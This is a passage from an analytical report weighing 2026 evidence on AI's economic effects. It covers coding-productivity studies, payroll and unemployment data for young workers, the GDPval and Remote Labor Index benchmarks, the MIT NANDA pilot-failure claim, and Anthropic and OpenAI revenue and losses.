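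Mert Demirer and Leon Musolff, who had worked on the three-company trials, also studied whether AI increased software releases and app use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. It estimated that autocomplete raised commits, the individual changes that a programmer saves, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work interactively with the developer and 180% with autonomous agents. Software releases rose by only about 30%. Across four app marketplaces there were moderately more new apps, but the paper found no increase in overall app use.

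### Felt speed and real value

By 2026 METR was relying more on surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April. The median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold or greater gain in value on at least two of the questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. The respondents also put their gain a year earlier, in March 2025, at 1.3 times, when developers in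 METR's first trial were losing time without noticing.

Speed and value differ even when everybody answers accurately. METR (2026) ranks three measures as follows, under some simplifying assumptions:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

"Old tasks" are the ones a person would choose without AI, and "new tasks" are the ones they choose with it. Suppose that fixing a bug takes a developer four hours with or without AI, and that making a chart for colleagues takes eight hours without AI and half an hour with it. Each chart is worth a quarter as much as a fix, and colleagues can use up to 16 a week. Without AI, the developer spends a 40-hour week on ten fixes and makes no charts. With AI, the developer completes eight fixes and 16 charts in the same time.

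| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | Ten fixes take 40 hours either way | 1× |
| Value | 8 fixes + 16 charts worth 4 fixes = 12, against 10 before | 1.2× |
| New tasks | The new week's work would take 160 hours without AI, against 40 | 4× |

A developer who says that AI makes them four times as fast and a manager who sees a gain of a fifth may both be right. METR (2026) tried to infer time saved from 5,305 records of its staff's work with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It used a language model to estimate how long each job would have taken without AI, and got savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven people. The staff had chosen to do these jobs with AI, so the figures belong at the top of the ranking. Toby Ord criticised the ranking's assumptions about how people value different outputs. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* reports that METR's economists accepted that these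 were simplifications, but said that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

### Which measure matters for timelines

Time per task, output per developer and finished products can all move by different amounts because writing code is only one step in making software. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade people to use it. Demirer and colleagues call this a weak-link pattern and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity this low means that more of one input makes up for very little of the other. If coding, *C*, and the human steps, *H*, count equally, a standard formula for output with that elasticity is

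output = ((*C*⁻³ + *H*⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3).

If *C* and *H* are both 1 before AI, a 180% rise in coding brings *C* to 2.8. If *H* stays at 1, output rises by only 24%, close to the 30% increase in releases. Unlimited code would raise output by 26%. But if AI also made the human steps 2.8 times as productive, matching the rise in coding, output would rise by 180%.

The long-timeline camp can therefore expect very capable coding agents to change the economy slowly as long as people remain the slowest step, and the figures on releases and app use support this expectation. These figures matter most for forecasts of AI's economic effects. They are less relevant to when AI companies will automate their own research because, as AI Futures Project argues, a lab doesn't have to wait for slower adopters. For that question, the useful measure is how much more valuable each researcher's work becomes, and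 METR worded its survey with this in mind. The METR researcher Kwa (2026) has inferred from the growth in Anthropic's code that AI makes each researcher's work there more than twice as valuable, though some of his colleagues disagree.

The weak links remain inside a lab, where people still choose the experiments and wait for computing power. So the timeline question is whether AI will also take over the steps around the code, and a trial of coding speed can't answer that, whatever its result. METR has urged the AI companies to survey their staff about value instead of speed, and to ask managers, who may judge the gain more soberly than the people who enjoy using the tools.

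## Productivity statistics and jobs

If AI were replacing workers or making them far more productive across the economy, payrolls, wages and output per hour would eventually change. Economists looked for those changes in 2025 and 2026, testing forecasts that differed greatly.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites two extreme forecasts. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, forecast that over ten years AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined.

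Acemoglu's figure comes from multiplying three estimates. AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, weighted by their cost. Firms would find it worth using for about 23% of those within ten years. Where they used it, costs would fall by about 14%. So

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. The 23% came from research on computer vision, and the cost saving came from experiments with early chatbots. If firms used AI for all the exposed tasks, the same formula would give 2.9%. It also leaves out any speed-up in scientific research, where the short-timeline camp expects the largest gains. Even so, it is a useful benchmark for modest expectations, because Acemoglu published the arithmetic as well as the answer.

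### Danish pay records

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including software developers, journalists, accountants and office clerks. In the late-2024 round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours.

They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among people who adopted chatbots with the change among similar people who did not:

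effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before).

Subtracting the second change removes whatever affected both groups, such as inflation or a weak economy. The estimated effects on earnings, hours and wages were close to zero. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%, even for people who used chatbots daily.

Low use does not explain the result. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Adopters were more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but there were too few of them to move the average.

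The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), presented its findings as a challenge to claims of imminent transformation. It estimated an average time saving of 3%. If a tenth of that saving had reached workers' pay, earnings would have risen by 0.3%, too little for the study to detect. The 2026 version has much the same estimates but emphasises how quickly work is being reorganised.

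The study's records stop in December 2024, before most firms could use agents. It also compares adopters with non-adopters, so it would miss any effect on both groups, such as a fall in pay across a whole occupation.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most widely cited evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

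Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

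Firms opened the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, separating requests that hand over a task from requests for help with one. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but not where they mostly asked for help. The team's explanation is that a model reproduces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, while experienced workers also have tacit knowledge from doing the job.

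The team calls its findings descriptive and does not claim that AI caused the gap, and its own checks show why. The table compares young people's employment growth in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, after adjusting for other differences between the occupations.

| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
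| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the data no longer rule out a gap of zero. Something other than AI, such as a glut of graduates, may have hurt graduate jobs. But if AI is best at what universities teach, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's own effect. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and exposed and unexposed jobs had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

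*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on government employment records, also estimates that early-career employment fell by 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch. It describes the drop in hiring as immediate, which is a little suspicious because few firms had reorganised their work around ChatGPT in its first months.

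### Remote work as a rival explanation

The Harvard economist David Deming thinks the timing of the relative decline in junior hiring suggests a cause other than AI. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in his newsletter Forked Lightning, he cites a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler and notes that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

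In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) count a beginner's future skills as part of what a firm gains by hiring them. Remote work reduces that gain because it makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning. Jobs that people can do from home are also largely the jobs that AI can help with. The two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical. A study that measures only exposure to AI can therefore mistake the effect of remote work for the effect of AI.

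They tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, a large increase in exposure to either one predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed both together, the remote-work effect survived, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They found a similar decline in junior hiring at firms and in regions that had actually advertised remote work. Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z’s Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026) reports that New York Fed research linked jobs that people can do remotely to as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic.

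Brynjolfsson's team used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work and found that accounting for it reduced the gap only from 17.9 points to 15.2. But the team tracks how many young people hold jobs at American firms up to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler track how new hires divide between junior and senior people in four countries up to 2025. Because remote work and AI exposure are so closely correlated, small choices about data can change which one appears responsible.

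Remote work probably explains part of the decline, especially its early start, but it explains the recent widening less well. Remote work spread in 2020 and 2021, and nobody stays in the 22-to-25 group for more than four years, so the effect of a one-time drop in hiring in 2022 should be nearly gone by 2026. Instead, the gap grew from 15% to 19% in the last year. The effects of remote work and AI may also be connected. Deming argues that remote work had already broken office jobs into routine, digital tasks that a machine can take over.

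Humlum proposes a different test, which is whether the firms that use AI most hire fewer beginners, as they should if AI were replacing them. Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs. Among the heaviest spenders on AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. In Denmark, young people's employment also fell in exposed occupations, but the firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for the decline.

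This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, in which a firm buys AI and stops hiring graduates, but weaker evidence that AI has no effect. Growing firms can afford both more software and more staff, and a firm that expands with AI may take customers from rivals, who then hire less.

### The class of 2026

Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that students who graduated in 2026, after using ChatGPT for nearly their whole degree, might face the highest graduate unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined this concern in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the government's monthly household survey.

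Graduate unemployment jumps every summer because new graduates start looking for work at the same time. Jacobs reports in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment* that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 with a bachelor's degree rose from 4.4% in April 2025 to 9.3% in August. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared summers only with other summers. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3% in June to August 2026, higher than a year earlier. That is within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% that TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives for summers since 2022, so Fink's fear did not come true that summer.

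Young graduates did not do significantly worse than older graduates or than young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two points to the unemployment rate, but the increase was still not significant. The study found some link between unemployment and remote work, but no significant link between unemployment and AI exposure.

This result and the payroll study can both be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a shop manager is employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't change, even though one fewer young person works in an exposed occupation. In ADP's data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. Employment in older groups grew by up to 11% over the same period. The household survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, so it could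 miss a modest effect in a narrow age group.

### Output per hour

Output per hour among American workers outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

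A rise of 0.7 points a year is ten times what Acemoglu expected AI to add. But the period of faster growth began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, when many low-paid workers lost their jobs, which raised average output per hour. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment of any kind, but total factor productivity excludes that effect.

A rough calculation shows why the national figures can't settle much yet. Todd reports that workers used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. If AI saved a quarter of the time on those tasks and workers turned all of it into extra output, the total gain would be about 1.4%, or a little under half a point a year over three years. The total would already be about twice Acemoglu's forecast for the whole decade. Yet the yearly gain is smaller than the Bureau's revision of second-quarter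 growth from 1.4% to 2.1%. If workers used the saved time for longer breaks or better slides, the gain would be smaller still.

Nothing in the data resembles the growth that a fully automated economy might produce, and the unemployment rate for all workers was 4.1% in June 2026. Small gains like those Acemoglu estimated and gains several times larger both remain possible.

### Two tests of paid work

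Payroll data show what employers did. Two tests from autumn 2025 were meant to measure whether AI could do the work if employers asked it to, and their results were very different.

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a human's work with a model's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the human or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It published no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

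The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, came out a month after GDPval. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, including architecture, game design, video and data analysis. The typical project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took far longer. Judges decided whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, and by early 2026 the best score was about 4%.

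| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Tasks written for the test by professionals | Finished freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, models, audio, video, code |
| Pass mark | As good as a professional's work, or better | Good enough for a paying client |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Most of the difference comes from the choice of work. GDPval tasks come with instructions and reference files already prepared, and language models are well suited to producing documents. Freelance projects often require a model to handle several kinds of file and to notice when a drawing looks wrong, which agents did badly. The time horizons reported earlier were also much shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen.

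Short-timeline readers tend to stress GDPval's rise, and long-timeline readers the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. They differ in which test they assume looks more like the economy. Neither samples whole jobs, since both leave out meetings, clients who change their minds and knowledge picked up over months. The launch scores are also a year old. The agents that scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index came out before the large gains of 2026 in long software tasks, so their failures are poor evidence of what agents can do now.

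### Slow diffusion, or too early to tell

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has had little visible effect on the statistics because diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, takes decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their essay, Narayanan sums up the future of work as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

Electricity is their standard comparison. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but at first owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the factory in the order of the work, which required new buildings and new skills. The Danish findings look like the beginning of such a process, with new tasks and reorganised work but no change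 in pay. A study from Yale and the Brookings Institution in October 2025 found that the mix of American jobs was changing no faster than it had with computers or the internet.

But a slow start fits other accounts too. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, objects that gradual effects at first do not show that AI is a technology like electricity. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, thinks their best arguments cast doubt on the speed and scale of the change but not on its direction.

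Short-timeline forecasters add that they did not expect large economic effects yet. Todd, like most forecasters, had predicted that AI would not have large effects on output or employment by now. In *AI 2027*, the feedback loop runs inside one company until that company has automated AI research, and the wider economy changes afterwards.

This defence is mostly fair. Suppose the short view gives a 10% chance that a large effect on jobs would have appeared by 2026, and the long view gives 2%. Seeing no large effect then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.92, which moves a reader who began at even odds to 48% on the short view. Had a large effect appeared, the ratio would have been 5, and the same reader would have moved to 83%. The absence of an effect is therefore weak evidence, but it counts slightly against the view of anyone who would have cited a large effect as support.

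### Patel's reply

Dwarkesh Patel accepts that the economy has changed little but rejects both explanations. In December 2025 he called talk of slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". He argued that if models really were like people on a server, firms would hire them faster than they hire people. A new AI employee could read all of a company's files in minutes, and a firm could copy the best one as often as it liked. Hiring a person is slow and risky because the employer can't be sure how good the candidate is, yet firms do it all the time.

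Patel thinks the main ability models lack is learning on the job. A person becomes useful over months of correction and practice, while a model begins every task with only its training and whatever notes somebody gives it. In an essay that June, he compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, then giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

The payroll study fits the account in which models have plenty of textbook knowledge but don't learn on the job. Such models would compete with beginners but not with experienced workers, which is the pattern in ADP's data. The study also fits the diffusion account, since firms find it easier to stop hiring than to reorganise.

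The reply to Patel is that employers need more than ability. Somebody has to be liable when an audit is wrong, and hospitals and banks must follow rules that assume a human did the work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about tacit knowledge applies here too. But they accept that strong AGI, which would learn as well as top professionals, would not be a normal technology, so they disagree with Patel mostly about how hard that ability is to build.

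Patel's timeline is between those of the two camps. In 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

### What would count against each reading

Several people did name something that jobs or output data could contradict, though few gave a threshold at which they would abandon their view.

| Who | Stated in advance | Position in late 2026 |
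|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | 10–20% unemployment possible within one to five years | 4.1% in June 2026; the period runs to 2030 |
| Acemoglu | Under 0.07 points a year added to total factor productivity over ten years | National data can't yet test it |
| Fink | Possibly the highest graduate unemployment in years in 2026 | Did not happen that summer |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers by late 2026 | Junior hiring in exposed jobs has fallen; the cause is disputed |
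| Todd | AI used for 12% of work tasks by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

Amodei's forecast is the easiest to check. If unemployment is still near 4% in mid-2030, the forecast was wrong, regardless of what AI can do by then.

Unemployment rising to 10% without a recession, or the job mix changing several times faster than it did with computers, would be hard to reconcile with the diffusion account, which expects AI to spread gradually over decades. The conditions that Narayanan and Kapoor have said would count against their view concern AI systems, not the level of employment. Acemoglu's estimate is precise, but AI's contribution to productivity could exceed it for years before anyone could separate that contribution from other influences.

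Ordinary jobs data doesn't contradict the short-timeline view until a lab claims to have automated AI research. If output and employment still looked ordinary several years after such a claim, that would be strong evidence against *AI 2027*'s account of what follows automation. The scenario also predicted a troubled job market for junior programmers at the end of 2026, so a healthy one would have counted against it.

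The economists who disagree about today's data expect larger effects later. Brynjolfsson, Deming and Humlum signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. Deming expects the change to take time and to be "very bumpy and messy".

New firms offer the best test between Patel's account and the diffusion account because they have no old departments to reorganise and no staff to retrain. If habits and old processes hold AI back, new firms should already have far fewer staff than their older competitors and be taking their business. If the models lack an ability that every job needs, new firms will have to hire people as before. Regulation and liability would slow both kinds of firm, so the comparison works best in lightly regulated industries such as software and marketing.

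## AI company revenue and failed business pilots

People in both camps also looked at what businesses pay for AI and whether they profit from it. In August 2025 a team at MIT reported that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, which seemed to contradict that finding.

### What the 95% counted

MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) opens with the claim that businesses had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". NANDA is a project at the MIT Media Lab that develops ways for AI agents to find and work with one another. According to Fortune (2025), its team held 150 interviews with business leaders, surveyed 350 employees and studied 300 public deployments of AI. The interviews covered 52 organisations.

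The 95% figure covers only AI systems that a firm builds for a particular task or buys from a specialist vendor. Of the organisations in the study, 60% had evaluated such a system, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production. The 95% therefore includes the 40% that had never evaluated one. Among organisations that ran a pilot, 75% did not reach production.

If these percentages describe the 52 organisations, 5% is about three of them. Even in a random sample of 52, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 16%, and nothing suggests NANDA chose the organisations at random.

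The team counted a tool as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. It relied on interviews instead of company accounts, so a tool that saved a little money, or that nobody mentioned, was counted as having "zero return". The team called its figures "directionally accurate" and warned that organisations may have defined success differently. It also reported that pilots built with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and those built in-house about 33%. Those rates can't describe the same pilots if 95% failed.

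General chatbots did much better, with about 83% of pilots leading to implementation. Workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal AI tools for their jobs. One lawyer's firm spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she kept drafting in ChatGPT. The team thought chatbots mainly helped individuals and did little for profit.

MIT NANDA blamed the failures on tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to a firm's work, which is close to Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that models can't learn on the job. The team had a stake in that diagnosis because it recommended agents with memory, connected by frameworks that include NANDA's own.

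The claim changed as it spread. Fortune first reported that about 5% of pilots achieve rapid revenue growth and the rest stall, which counts pilots instead of organisations and uses a different standard of success. NANDA's own summary had also switched between the two units. Sam Altman had recently said that investors were overexcited about AI, and AI shares fell that week. Three days after its first story, Fortune wrote that investors had read the study as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was not quite what the research showed.

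### Run rates and revenue earned

AI companies usually announce a run rate, or annualised revenue, which projects a short recent period over a whole year. A company that took in $5 billion last month has a run rate of $60 billion, however little it earned before that. The faster revenue grows, the further run rate exceeds actual revenue. If monthly revenue grows at a constant percentage rate to ten times its level of a year earlier, the company has earned about 43% of its run rate over those twelve months.

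Anthropic first published its accounts in October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not part-year figures. The firmest figures available are therefore Anthropic's totals for 2024 and 2025, reproduced in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). OpenAI is still private, and its quarterly results became public through press reports on an investor presentation, summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

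| Company and period | Amount | Measure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | Revenue earned | Audited accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Revenue earned | Audited accounts |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Revenue earned | Filing, interim accounts |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $81 billion | Run rate | Filing, company's own measure |
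| OpenAI, 2024 | $6 billion | Annualised | OpenAI's finance chief |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over $20 billion | Annualised | OpenAI's finance chief |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | Revenue earned | Press reports on investor presentation |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Annualised | Unnamed sources |

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports the $81 billion run rate with a warning that growth may slow. If Anthropic earned revenue at that rate throughout the fourth quarter, it would add about $20 billion, bringing its 2026 revenue to about $53 billion, two-thirds of the run rate.

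OpenAI calculates its annualised revenue by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a Wall Street Journal story, reports that this figure did not grow in October or November and was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast. The Journal's sources mainly blamed a lukewarm response to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2.

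Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed too, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). In the spring, Todd had asked whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year or fall back to OpenAI's usual three- or fourfold once it caught up. Growth of 47% a quarter is about 4.6-fold a year, which suggested it was falling back. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and the $81 billion run rate suggests he was right.

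### Why pilots can fail while revenue soars

A small number of customers account for most of Anthropic's revenue. Nearly 12,000 customers who each spend more than $100,000 a year supplied 74% of it in the first half of 2026, Grandhi (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*. Five customers supplied about 25% over the first nine months, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*.

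Anthropic's prospectus gives a net revenue retention rate of about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) explains that customers who together spent $100 a year ago now spend about $900, even counting those who cut back or left.

Suppose 1,000 firms try one company's AI. Fifty of them find a use for it and spend $1 million each, and the other 950 spend $20,000 each on pilots that fail. The AI company earns $69 million. The next year the 950 stop paying and the 50 spend ten times as much, so the company earns $500 million, about seven times its earlier revenue, even though the pilots failed at 95% of the firms.

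Some AI company revenue comes from individual subscribers rather than business pilots. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, and some of them use it at work without their employer's involvement. Customers also pay AI companies for the computing used in failed pilots until they end them.

In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI in any part of the business rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. The survey counts each firm once, and most firms are small, so a bank that spends $50 million on AI has the same weight as a bakery that writes its menus with a chatbot.

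McKinsey's August 2026 survey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. That is about seven times NANDA's 5%, which suggests NANDA's "zero return" finding was too pessimistic. However, McKinsey's firms also judged their own results and could count even a tiny effect.

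The flat 37% is still better evidence for the long-timeline camp than the 95%, because more large firms were scaling agents while the share of firms seeing a benefit in their accounts didn't grow. However, the 37% doesn't measure how much those firms gained, so it would stay the same even if AI's contribution to profit grew tenfold at every one of them.

### Revenue as a benchmark

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it's the hardest to game. A company can train a model on questions that resemble a test, but it can't as easily make thousands of businesses pay more every month. He adds that competition from free models probably keeps prices below what the work is worth to customers.

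Anthropic's accounts support part of this argument. According to Grandhi, the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that served its customers. This is evidence against a common suspicion among sceptics that AI companies buy customers by selling below cost, though the figure leaves out the much larger cost of developing the models. Models released in the previous six months generated more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, so customers pay for improvements.

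Revenue beat most forecasts. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* forecast $38 billion for its largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast for frontier AI companies was $225 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined total of about $131 billion in November, so his forecast was probably too high.

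### The bubble argument

HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from computer coding. The long-timeline camp argues that because code is easy to check, fast growth in coding revenue is weak evidence that customers will soon pay as much for work that is harder to check.

Some of the money also comes from within the AI industry. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its terms of service supplied 5–7% of its 2026 revenue before it cut them off in August. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), these customers probably included other AI labs training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic did not name its five largest customers, so outsiders can't tell how many of them are AI companies that depend on investors' money.

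Suppliers also help finance AI companies. Amazon is Anthropic's investor, lender, cloud provider, customer and competitor. When Anthropic listed its shares, chip and cloud companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet bought $26 billion of them in a private sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). This money does not count as revenue. It goes towards Anthropic's computing bills and lets Anthropic buy more from some of the same companies, so their sales partly depend on their own investment.

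Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed from investors using notes that convert into shares, and the charge reflects the notes' rise in value as the company became more valuable. Its operating loss, the amount it lost running the business, was $693 million.

OpenAI's losses are much heavier. It lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, notes that this loss is an adjusted figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives the operating loss as $13.5 billion.

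The greatest danger for Anthropic and OpenAI is that they have promised to buy computing power years ahead, while most of their customers can leave at any time. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. It can cancel some contracts, including one with SpaceX from 2027. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade.

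Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The filings imply that it fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, when the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. The figure must rise again for Anthropic to pay for the capacity it has ordered.

In a bubble, investors pay too much for future profits, which can happen even if the technology works. Many internet companies failed after the crash of 2000, while use of the internet kept growing. But a crash would affect timelines because AI companies use revenue and investors' money to pay for larger training runs and more experiments. Someone who expects AGI from continued scaling should move their timeline later if the money runs out, even if they remain confident in scaling.

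Anthropic's share price doesn't settle the question, because investors were unsure of the company's value. The shares went on sale on 18 November at $83, above the planned range, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including employees' stock. Investors had discussed $2 trillion in October. The price later dropped below $83, then rose to 45% above it by early December.

### What revenue can show about AGI

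A product can earn a great deal without being anything like AGI. Google's advertising business, for example, brings in more than $200 billion a year. Treating AI revenue as a sign that AGI is near assumes that the revenue grows because models can do a wider range of work, but it could also grow because customers buy much more of one kind of work.

Very low revenue is somewhat more informative. An AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would compete for a large part of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of $131 billion, about 0.1% of the world's $118 trillion annual output. Either today's models are far from AGI, as Patel argues, or firms have been slow to use what the models can do, as the diffusion account holds.

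If the combined revenue kept growing at Anthropic's third-quarter pace, it would pass $10 trillion in less than three years. Customers would hardly pay that much unless AI were doing a large share of the world's office work. So either AI becomes far more capable and widely used by 2029, as short-timeline readers expect, or growth slows well before then, as long-timeline readers expect. Both groups would expect the revenue figures up to 2026, so extending the trend doesn't settle which is right.

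A breakdown of revenue by type of work would be more informative. Anthropic is expanding into law, finance and healthcare, where mistakes are harder to spot than in code. If customers there spent as heavily as software companies do, and paid for work that nobody checks line by line, the objection about coding would be much weaker.

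## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

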